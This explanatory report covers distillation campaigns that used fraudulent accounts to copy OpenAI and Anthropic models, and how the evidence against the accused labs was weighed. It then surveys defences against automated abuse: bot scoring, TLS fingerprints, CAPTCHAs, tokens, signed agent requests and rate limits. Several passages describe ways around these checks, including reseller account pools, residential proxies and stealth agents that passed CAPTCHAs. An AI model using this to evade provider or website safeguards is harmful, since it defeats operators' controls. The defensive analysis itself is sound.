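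OpenAI aims to leave copiers with less material, obtained more slowly and at a higher price, but does not expect bans to end the copying, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the same document. If a new account costs a reseller c dollars and delivers n answers before the provider bans it, each answer costs an extra c/n dollars. A $2 account therefore adds about 0.3 cents per answer if it lasts for 670 answers, and about 3 cents if it lasts for only 67. An extra 3 cents would be a lot for a short answer from a small model, which may be worth half a cent, but would hardly matter to someone collecting the results of long agent tasks worth $2 each.

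The number of bans is a poor measure of how well this works. It can rise because detection has improved or because resellers are opening more accounts, and it leaves out the accounts that OpenAI missed. Group bans also make mistakes more harmful. Students at one university may share network addresses, and a company may pay for many employees with one card, so a false link could cut off all of them. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI does not report how many legitimate requests it stopped by mistake.

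Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the July campaign began at a low level on 1 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, four weeks after it started and three days after its peak. OpenAI then tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

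Since 20 November, OpenAI's terms of use have also required prior approval for any service that connects third parties directly to its models, but not for a business that builds a model into its own application. Resellers who already break the rules are unlikely to apply, but OpenAI can now ban them for lacking approval, without having to show that any of their customers was training a model.

### Tracing the accounts to a laboratory

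Anthropic says that the accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Such patterns can show that accounts are linked, but they do not necessarily identify the customers, because any reseller's pool of accounts might show the same patterns whoever its customers are.

Anthropic says it has stronger evidence, and attributes each campaign "with high confidence". It says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers there, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies told Anthropic they had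 seen the same actors on their own platforms.

MiniMax's quick switch to a new model is weak evidence by itself, because many honest customers also switch on the first day. A match with named employees is much stronger evidence, but it identifies the sender without showing what the sender did with the answers. Engineers at an AI company may use Claude just to write software, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool both for that and for distillation.

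Anthropic's main evidence that the answers went into training is the content of the prompts. Some asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Somebody assembling training data would have more reason to request this in bulk than an ordinary customer would. The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. Anthropic presents its report as making "the evidence available", yet it published only one approximate example of a prompt and none of the account data.

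OpenAI has given less support for its accusation against Moonshot. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on the company's behalf, and says it is unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further details "for security reasons". The refusal is reasonable because publishing the clues would show attackers which traces to remove, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether OpenAI is right.

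The government's accusations add less independent support if the agencies relied on information from the same companies instead of gathering their own evidence.

### Errors in the agencies' advisory

The advisory's timeline contains clear errors. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek used twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is based. But three of those models came out too late to be distilled in that period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

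The list fits R1 itself even less well. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1: all four versions of Claude, both versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, but GPT-5 came out too late to have been used for the May update.

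These errors also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the company's technical report on the original V3, so the hidden costs cannot include answers from models that did not yet exist when V3 was trained. DeepSeek could have used answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the agencies give no quantities for them.

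The list for Moonshot has problems too. It names "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as two models, though the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to learn from it. These problems make the advisory poor evidence of which answers went into which model, but they don't show that the companies are innocent. The agencies may have merged findings from different periods or copied names from prompts and files without checking them.

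The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The number of requests cannot establish this, because it measures how much a laboratory collected, not how much its model improved. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, although that count covers only one provider and an unknown period. Just Security, which favours sanctions against the laboratories, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers.

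### Replies and criticism

In response to the April memo, China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", Uren reports. This general denial does not address payment records or the identities of particular employees. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's September allegation, but his article includes no reply from the company.

Critics in the United States have focused on the accusers' motives. The companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, some of which give away models that are good enough for many customers. Anthropic's report argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy the company already supported. It says that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so that progress does not prove the restrictions have failed. OpenAI's November document also supports tighter export controls, along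 with a law that would let the government impose sanctions on foreign copiers.

A commercial or political motive is a reason to doubt some claims more than others. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges in its own records, and inventing them would be risky. Judging how much those exchanges contributed to a rival's success is a matter of judgement, and a company has less evidence for such a claim and more reason to exaggerate it. Qian, a scholar quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, observes that beliefs about how China's AI industry rose are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

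Other critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to Anthropic's report. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, who alleged that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic also faced a separate case over collecting content from Reddit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data.

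The comparison matters for deciding which rules would be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed. Defenders of the American companies can argue that reading public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false pretences to get around a ban, though this argument is weaker for books from pirate libraries. A rule against training on someone else's text without permission would also be hard to limit to machine-written text.

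### Sharing indicators between companies

The NSA, CISA and FBI make three recommendations to American AI companies. The first is to detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subscriptions whose usage is far out of proportion to their price. The second is to alter answers subtly when a company suspects distillation, to make them less useful for training. But several of the Chinese companies' systems allegedly test the quality of answers to detect such changes, and honest customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers. The third is to share information, so that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators can compare the activity each sees.

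Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign, a weakness that none can fix without sharing information. Suppose a reseller divides 20,000 accounts equally among four providers, so that each sees only 5,000. If one provider bans its share, the reseller's software can send the same requests to the other three, increasing the campaign's traffic to each by a third. A warning from the first provider would let the others look for the same payment cards, addresses and timing before the extra traffic arrives.

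Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to work together against distillation (Urwin, 2026, *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). OpenAI later shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers. According to OpenAI, other companies' models had the same flaw in how they protected reasoning, so the warning was useful even to providers that this reseller network had never reached.

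AI companies cooperating against model theft are unsure what information antitrust rules allow them to share, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in The Slop News' *ai rivals unite against chinese model theft*. The White House promised in April to share information with the companies and help them coordinate. Uren doubts this will do much because the same measures did little to stop earlier theft of intellectual property. He argues for stronger restrictions on chips.

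Shared indicators also have to be accurate and recent. An address that belonged to a residential proxy yesterday may carry only a family's own traffic today, and if four companies block addresses from the same outdated list, that family loses access to all four. Payment details stay useful for longer but reveal more about the customer. OpenAI advises companies to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners. Without common standards, a reseller can move its accounts to whichever provider requires the most evidence before banning them.

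## How edge networks recognise and challenge bots

An AI company usually needs many requests before it can link accounts to one operator, but an edge network has to judge each request within milliseconds, before the model runs. An anonymous visitor to a chatbot also has no account to examine. The edge network therefore looks at the request's IP address, the software that sent it and what the visitor did on the page beforehand.

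This evidence arrives in stages. The edge server receives the client's IP address as soon as the client connects, and gets information about the client's software while the two set up encryption and when the client requests the page. A script can inspect the browser or record mouse movements only after the page has loaded.

### Address reputation

Edge networks keep records of who owns each network address, whether it belongs to a data centre or a home internet provider, and whether abusive traffic has come from it before. Looking up an address takes almost no computation and stops crude bots that run on rented servers.

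But an IP address with a good reputation can protect even an obvious bot. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent 12 automated tools to test websites with different defences (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Three were simple download programs such as cURL, three were frameworks that let a script control a real browser, and six were AI agents that can navigate a website on their own. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools let all three download programs through, even though the programs openly identified themselves. The researchers believe the requests got through because they came from university addresses with a good reputation.

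Residential proxies give attackers a similar advantage. Two of the agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, can run in the cloud, but they connected from 35 and 34 different networks respectively. A reputation service classed at most 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses.

An IP address's bad reputation can also affect legitimate users who share it. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. Giotsas and Fayed found in *One IP address, many users* that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from others, even though bots made up a smaller average share of it (7% compared with 13.1%). A limit on each address counts everyone's requests together, so many people browsing normally can exceed it. This mostly affects users in Africa and parts of Asia, where providers have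 fewer addresses per customer.

### Fingerprints of the encrypted connection

A browser and a server use a standard called TLS to agree on an encryption method before they exchange encrypted data. The browser starts with an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a Python script send different lists, so the message helps identify the client software even when the client changes its IP address.

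JA3, which Salesforce researchers introduced in 2017, turns these lists into a short code called a hash. Identical lists always give the same hash, and any change, even in the order, gives a different one. In early 2023, Chrome began shuffling its extensions for each connection. Sixteen extensions can appear in about 21 trillion different orders (16!), so one copy of Chrome could produce a new JA3 hash almost every time it connected.

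JA4, which the company FoxIO released later that year, solves this problem by sorting the lists first. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, explain the fingerprint of a version of Chrome on Linux, which begins with "t13d1516h2":

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the traditional transport protocol of the web |
| 13 | The client supports TLS version 1.3 |
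| d | The client named a domain, not just a numerical address |
| 15 | The client listed 15 cipher suites |
| 16 | The client listed 16 extensions |
| h2 | The client prefers HTTP/2, a version of the web's message format |

Two hashes follow. The first covers the sorted cipher suites, and the second covers the sorted extensions and the client's signature methods. Cloudflare's software can read a Client Hello in about a microsecond, which is fast enough to check every connection.

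A fingerprint identifies a type of software, not a user. According to Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*, a mobile app often produces the same JA3 fingerprint on every customer's phone. An operator can use the fingerprint to recognise its own app, but not to distinguish an honest customer from someone who abuses the app.

Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, rate JA4's protection high against ordinary scripts and medium against tools that imitate a browser's Client Hello. They rate it low or non-existent against a program that controls a real browser, because the browser itself makes the connection. Bocharov and Martinetti, whose employer sells fingerprint-based detection, also concede that fingerprints "can be easily spoofed".

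Jarad and Bıçakcı report that a classifier using JA4 data was about 98.6% accurate, but this figure is unreliable. They labelled a record as a malicious bot if its application name contained the word "bot", and they list the application name among the classifier's inputs. The classifier could therefore have predicted the label from the name alone.

### HTTP headers and browser scripts

Once the connection is encrypted, the browser sends its HTTP request, with headers that give the browser's name and version, the operating system and usually the user's preferred language. A client can put anything in these headers, so edge networks also look for contradictions. If the headers name Chrome but the Client Hello matches a Python library, a script probably sent the request.

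Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser set-ups. Sites blocked headless Chromium, a browser that runs without a visible window, on 15% of visits, compared with 7% for the other set-ups. In three quarters of the cases where a site blocked only the headless browser, its HTTP headers alone triggered the block. Scripts on 46% of sites looked for properties that exist only in automated browsers. Many sites evidently collect this evidence without using it to block visitors.

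Scripts can also read the screen size, the number of processor cores, the installed fonts and the browser's permissions. Agents that run in the cloud often stand out because their machines are all alike. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Attempts to disguise a tool can make it more conspicuous. For example, the stealth mode of the agent Crawl4AI reported a non-standard value for one permission.

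Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each browser-based tool, and human visitors, from different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Address | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection (JA4) | 45.4% |
| Address and encrypted connection | 80.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The best result probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a public website. All the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux laptops, and the training data included examples of every tool in the test. The study therefore can't show how often the classifier would flag people with unusual browsers as bots, or how well it would recognise a new agent.

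An agent that runs on a customer's own computer is harder to recognise from any of this evidence, because it can use the customer's IP address, browser and cookies.

### Behaviour over a session

People and programs use a page differently. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 students with seven AI agents as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

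A classifier that used only this behaviour achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. Browser properties alone gave 0.82, partly because several agents looked the same when they ran on the same computer. When Wang and colleagues tested the behavioural classifier on tasks it had not seen in training, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised those scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. A behavioural classifier trained on a shop's checkout page may therefore work poorly on the shop's chatbot.

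Observing behaviour also takes time. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of evidence, and after three minutes with behaviour alone. A chatbot visitor can send several questions in the first minute, and the operator pays for every answer, so the operator has to use weaker evidence to decide whether to answer the first few.

Bots can also evade detection by imitating human users. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) disguised both an agent's browser and its behaviour. The agent got past the defences in 89% of a benchmark's tests, although either disguise alone remained detectable. Little is known about how well behavioural detection works against real attackers. Jarad and Bıçakcı found no published study that tested mouse or keyboard analysis on bot traffic from outside the laboratory.

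### From signals to a score and an action

Edge networks combine these signals into a bot score. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1, which means Cloudflare is almost certain a program sent the request, to 99, which means it is almost certain a person did. Cloudflare classes scores from 2 to 29 as "likely automated" and 30 or more as "likely human".

For large customers, Cloudflare first compares each request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and gives clear matches a score of 1. A machine-learning model trained on traffic from Cloudflare's whole network produces most of the other scores. An invisible script looks for headless browsers. A cookie lets Cloudflare consider the visitor's earlier requests, so one odd request is less likely to get an honest person blocked.

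The operator of a large network can detect patterns that no single website could. Cloudflare's *Signals Intelligence* lists the statistics customers can get on a JA4 fingerprint's traffic over the past hour, including how much of it came from browsers and how the fingerprint ranks by number of addresses. Bocharov and Martinetti report that some customers blocked an unfamiliar fingerprint, then discovered that it belonged to a new browser release. A fingerprint that suddenly appears at millions of addresses is more likely to come from a browser update than from an attack on one website.

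The website's operator decides what to do with the score. Emmons (2025), in *AI and LLM Bot Management Has Become a Business-Critical Issue*, explains that Akamai's customers can allow a bot, block it, challenge it, slow its requests down (tarpitting) or send it different content, such as a product page without prices. A chatbot operator should slow requests at the edge, because once a request reaches the model, it takes up GPU memory for as long as it runs.

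The right threshold for blocking depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a request is automated, B the loss from serving a bot, and H the loss from turning away an honest visitor. Blocking is cheaper on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose that turning away an honest visitor costs a shop $1 in lost sales. If answering a request costs the shop half a cent, it should block the request only when it is more than 99.5% certain that a bot sent it. If answering costs $2, the threshold falls to about 33%. The threshold also falls if a block stops later requests. At half a cent per answer, a block that prevents 1,000 calls saves $5, which lowers the threshold to about 17%.

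Cloudflare converts its estimate to its own scale, and scores can shift when it retrains the model, so an operator has to estimate p by checking what share of past requests at each score came from honest visitors. For uncertain cases, a challenge is often better than a block, because an honest visitor who passes it loses only a little time.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The original kind, which used distorted text, stopped working years ago. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 20 newer puzzle types, leaves out distorted text and simple image classification because even basic models can solve them.

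Many websites now use invisible checks instead, which examine the browser and show a puzzle only to suspicious visitors or to nobody. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 produces a score without a puzzle, and Cloudflare's Turnstile usually needs at most a click. Fayolle and colleagues tested both, along with Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA, and Anubis, which gives the browser a computing task. They ran the six agents in 16 set-ups, with different models and stealth settings. The table shows how many tools or set-ups got through each defence.

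| Defence | Download programs (of 3) | Browser automation (of 3) | AI agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Prosopo and Anubis with basic rules | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Turnstile and free bot blocking with basic rules | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Prosopo was the most effective single defence, and adding other open-source measures did not stop any more agents. Both versions of an agent called OpenClaw got through every defence, as did Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. Some of the agents' failures had little to do with the puzzle. With its other model, for example, Claude for Chrome found the right place to click in the Prosopo test but didn't manage to click it.

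These tests took place in early 2026, and agents with newer models may do better. *HLL* (2026) tested eight leading AI agents on interactive CAPTCHAs and still found large differences in performance between puzzle types. The agents did worse on cluttered pages, and worse again when the test also checked whether they had reached the correct answer through a valid sequence of actions. This suggests that a CAPTCHA should check how a visitor solves it as well as the answer.

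Attackers can pay people to solve even a puzzle that defeats every model, and services that employ low-paid workers to do this have existed for years. A CAPTCHA is therefore better understood as a cost added to each attempt than as a barrier. Vercel, which sells an invisible alternative, says image CAPTCHAs "no longer hold up against modern attackers".

### Proof of work

Proof of work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation that is hard to complete but easy to check. The server sends a random text, and the browser has to find a number that, when added to the text, produces a hash beginning with k zero bits. Hashes are unpredictable, so the browser can only try one number after another, which takes an average of 2^k attempts. Each extra zero bit doubles the browser's work, but the server still needs only one calculation to check the result.

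Anubis, which works this way, stopped the download programs but none of the tools that used a real browser. The download programs can't run the script, and Anubis probably also recognised the names in their headers.

Making a visitor's computer complete a task before each call usually costs attackers too little to protect a language model. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, a one-second task adds roughly one cent per thousand calls. A thousand stolen calls to a small model like the one behind Vercel's documentation chatbot might sell for 50 cents. Each task would have to run for about 45 seconds to use up that revenue. Honest visitors would have to wait just as long, or longer on old phones.

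### Device attestation and anonymous tokens

Device attestation uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a phone or computer. The device signs a message with the key, which proves that it is genuine hardware and can show that nobody has tampered with its software. An attacker needs real devices, which are harder to obtain in bulk than IP addresses. But if a device used the same key on every website, the sites could track its owner.

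Privacy Pass, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2024, lets a device prove to a website that it is genuine without revealing its owner's identity. Apple's Private Access Tokens are based on the same idea. The device first proves itself to a trusted party, and an issuer then signs a token that the device can present to the website. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the token without seeing it.

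An example with small numbers shows how one version of this works, though real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. Suppose the issuer's public numbers are 33 and 3, and its secret number is 7. The device wants a signature on the token 5. To hide the token, it picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises this 7 to the power of its secret number and returns the remainder after division by 33, which is 28. The device divides 28 by its random 2 and gets 14, the signature. Any website can verify it, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 and 14 when the device uses them later.

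The issuer can also limit how many tokens each device receives. If a chatbot required one token per question and each device could get 100 a day, an attacker would need about 18,700 devices to run for a day at the peak rate of the attack on Vercel.

A token shows only that a device is genuine, not that a person is using it. An AI agent on a customer's own laptop could present valid tokens, and so could an attacker's rack of real phones. People with older or unusual devices may be unable to get tokens at all, so websites need another way to let them in. Fayolle and colleagues expect defences to rely more on such tokens, but did not test any.

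### Signed requests from declared agents

Web Bot Auth takes the opposite approach by letting honest bots identify themselves. A bot can already give its name in a header, but an impostor can use the same name, and Akamai has built checks for bots that pretend to be well-known ones. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, propose that bots sign their requests instead. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, but the September 2026 version is still a draft.

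The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the website's name, the web address of the public key, and the signature's creation and expiry times. Without any prior agreement with the operator, the website can fetch the public key, check the signature, and then allow, limit or block all of that agent's requests.

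The minimum signature gives weak protection to an inference API because it does not cover the request body, which normally contains the prompt. Anyone who intercepts a signed request could therefore resend it to the same website with a different prompt until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can prevent this substitution by also signing a hash of the body. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. A service that accepts prompts would do well to require the signed hash, along with a number that the agent can use only once.

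A valid signature also does not show that the agent is harmless. According to the draft, an operator can abandon one web address and start again with another. The signature does not identify the person using the agent either. If one customer of a popular agent scrapes a chatbot, blocking the agent's signature also blocks all its other customers, much as blocking a shared network address does.

Agents also have little reason to sign their requests unless websites treat them better for it. Wang and colleagues list four agents that did not use Web Bot Auth: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, Manus was the only one of the seven agents that could not complete its tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself. An operator that wants agents to identify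 themselves honestly could give signed requests higher limits than unsigned ones.

### Checking every request or once per session

Many websites challenge a visitor once and then accept every request that follows. This is convenient for people, but it lets attackers spread the cost of passing one check over many calls. If passing a check costs an attacker c and unlocks n calls, the cost per call is c/n. For example, if a check costs one cent to pass and unlocks a session of 1,000 calls, each call costs a thousandth of a cent.

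Suppose a reseller charges 0.05 cents per call, a tenth of the half-cent price of an answer. A single one-cent check covering 1,000 calls would take only 2% of the reseller's revenue, but a check on every call would cost 20 times what the call brings in. The adapters that resellers use strengthen the case for frequent checks, because they can send many buyers' requests through one chatbot session.

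An operator therefore doesn't always have to check every call. If a stolen call sells for v, the attacker loses money whenever n is smaller than c/v. In this example c/v is 20, so one check for every ten calls would be enough. For expensive models, even a check on every call may cost too little to deter the attacker. An agent call that costs $2 might sell for 20 cents, and a one-cent check would take only 5% of that. Vercel's claim that defeating a check on every call "isn't worth the cost" even at high inference prices is therefore true only if passing the check costs more than the stolen call sells for.

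The cost c can also fall over time. Once an attacker has written software that passes a check automatically, each further pass costs little more than running a browser. If the software cost F to develop and makes q calls before the operator changes the check, development adds F/q to the cost of each call. An operator that changes its checks often keeps q small, so the attacker has to pay for new development before recovering what the last version cost.

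Frequent checks also burden honest visitors. Comparing a fingerprint takes microseconds, which nobody notices while waiting seconds for an answer, but a visible puzzle before every message would make a chatbot frustrating to use. Only invisible checks can run that often, and they raise privacy concerns because they collect details of people's devices and behaviour. Those details could also be used to track visitors across websites, so an operator should keep them no longer than the check requires.

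Invisible checks can also misjudge people with disabilities. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move a mouse, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, as some agents do. The students in Wang and colleagues' study were not a broad sample of the public, so its results are a poor guide to how often this would happen.

Errors also add up over a conversation. If a check wrongly flags a fraction f of honest requests, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a conversation of m messages at least once is

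1 − (1 − f)^m

If every message is checked with a false positive rate of 1%, a person who sends 20 messages has an 18% chance of being interrupted, compared with 1% for a single check at the start. The 18% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. The same unusual browser will probably trigger the check repeatedly, so most people will never notice it and a few will be unable to use the chatbot at all.

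A sensible compromise is to run the invisible check on every request but give anyone it flags another way through, such as logging in or completing a challenge that works with a screen reader. The pass they receive should expire after a few calls, so that an attacker can't buy one and use it a thousand times.

### When the honest client is a program

All these methods assume that honest visitors are people or declared bots, which isn't true of a developer API. Its honest clients are programs, so showing that a caller is a bot doesn't help distinguish an attacker from an honest client. Cloudflare advises sites that expect many API requests not to use one of its detection methods, which looks for departures from a site's normal traffic.

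A request that comes from a data centre or has a Python library's fingerprint is suspicious on a shop's website but normal on an API, where most customers run their software on rented servers. Requests from home internet addresses are not proof of abuse either, because programmers use coding tools from home.

Edge signals can still help if the operator compares them with the account's own history. Suppose a Java program on one network has always used a company's API key, and then Python scripts start using it from 200 home IP addresses. Someone has probably stolen the key, even though neither Python nor a home IP address would be suspicious on its own.

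Fingerprints can also help link accounts, but only if they are rare. If one operator uses the same software for all its accounts, they will all share a fingerprint. The probability that an unrelated account matches it equals the share of customers who have that fingerprint. If 30% of customers use the same popular library, a match is only about three times as likely for linked accounts as for unrelated ones, which is weak evidence. If only one account in 10,000 has the fingerprint, a match is 10,000 times as likely for linked accounts. A reseller can therefore hide among honest customers by using the most common library.

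Websites now face the same difficulty, as customers begin to send agents to shop or book train tickets. A shop may lose sales if it blocks every agent, but it may end up paying for a scraper's questions if it admits them all. Emmons suggests letting an agent read product pages but requiring a person to confirm at checkout. A chatbot could similarly let a customer's agent ask about a delivery but refuse to write code for it or answer thousands of questions about the catalogue. To enforce these limits, the operator needs to know what the client is asking for, how much it uses and who is responsible for it, whether or not the client is human.

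## Rate limits, spending caps and identity checks

An operator can limit how much a client uses without deciding whether the client is a person or a program. A rate limit restricts use over a short period such as a minute, and a spending cap restricts total cost over a longer one. Both apply to an identity, usually an account, an API key or a network address, so an attacker who can obtain more identities can evade them.

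### How a token bucket works

Many APIs, including Claude's, enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. These "tokens" are permits to make a request, not the tokens that a model reads and writes.

Each client has a bucket that holds up to C permits and gains f permits per second. The server stores only b, the number of permits left, and the time it last updated that number. When a request arrives t seconds later, the server sets the number of permits to

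min(C, b + ft)

If the bucket then contains at least one permit, the server removes one and accepts the request. Otherwise it refuses, normally with the error code 429, "Too Many Requests".

Suppose a bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every two seconds.

| Time | Permits available | Requests | Accepted | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
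| 30 seconds | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Between the second and third rows, 26 seconds of refilling would add 13 permits, but the bucket has room for only 10. In any period of t seconds, the client can make at most C + ft requests, which is 40 in any one minute with these settings. The capacity C determines how large a burst the server accepts. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a burst can fail even when the total for the minute is low.

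### Fixed and sliding windows

With a fixed-window rate limit, the server counts a client's requests and resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. This is simple, but it allows bursts around the reset. If the limit is 50 requests a minute, a client can send 50 in the last second of one minute and another 50 in the first second of the next.

The server could instead store the time of every request and count those in the past 60 seconds. That is exact but takes a lot of memory and processing. Cloudflare chose a compromise called a sliding window, as explained by Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. The server keeps one count for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spaced. If a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, three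 quarters of the previous minute still falls within the past 60 seconds. The estimate is therefore

42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

which is just under a limit of 50. If all 42 requests had come in the last second of the previous minute, the true figure would be 60. Such errors were rare in practice. Desgats reports that the method wrongly accepted or refused 0.003% of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources.

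Any of these methods can count something other than requests. For example, a bucket can hold 500,000 model tokens, and a 6,000-token prompt removes 6,000 of them.

### Limiting model tokens, simultaneous requests and money

Vercel's *WAF Rate Limiting* gives the firewall's default limit as 100 requests a minute. A client at this limit costs the operator 50 cents a minute if each request costs half a cent, as in the April attack on Vercel's chatbot, but $200 a minute if each is an agent prompt that costs $2.

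Model providers therefore limit model tokens as well. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 may send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens and receive 100,000 output tokens each minute. A customer whose requests matched the averages in *A Year in LLM Serving*, about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens, would reach the input limit after 85 requests. A customer could make all 4,000 requests only if the requests averaged no more than 125 input tokens and 25 output tokens each.

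AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts input and output tokens against a single quota on its Bedrock service but gives output more weight. According to *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token from a Claude model uses 5, 10 or 15 tokens of quota, depending on the version. Neither AWS nor Anthropic counts cached input, which takes little compute to process. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, the customer can send five times as much input as the stated limit.

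A concurrency limit caps how many requests a client can have in progress at once. By Little's law, the average number in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. At one request per second, a client whose answers take two seconds has about two requests in progress, while one whose answers take five minutes has about 300. Each request in progress occupies GPU memory, so an attacker can exhaust that memory by requesting long answers. A concurrency limit suits this problem because a long answer automatically uses more of the client's allowance by holding its place for longer, so the operator doesn't have to predict its length.

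Spending caps account for price differences between models. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that can give each user a separate dollar budget, so one abusive user can't use up everyone else's. When a budget runs out, the gateway can refuse requests or send them to a cheaper model.

Short-term spending limits are particularly useful against stolen keys. Anthropic's monthly caps range from $500 to $200,000. A thief with a large customer's key could reach the monthly cap in a few days, and the customer would then lose service until the next month unless Anthropic agreed to raise the cap. Google also limits some customers' spending in any ten-minute period, to $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on higher ones. At the $200 limit, a thief could spend at most $28,800 a day, while some victims of key theft have lost more than $100,000 in a day.

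A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has to set limits for its own visitors. OpenAI applies its limits to each organisation and project, so all of a business's visitors share its allowance. OpenAI advises businesses to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it.

### Reserving tokens for an answer of unknown length

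Both the edge and the gateway have to accept or refuse a request before the length of the answer is known. Cloudflare's *Token counting* describes a tool that estimates the length of each prompt at the edge, but not of the answer. For the attack puzzles in *ReasoningBomb*, counting only the prompt would have missed 99% of the tokens.

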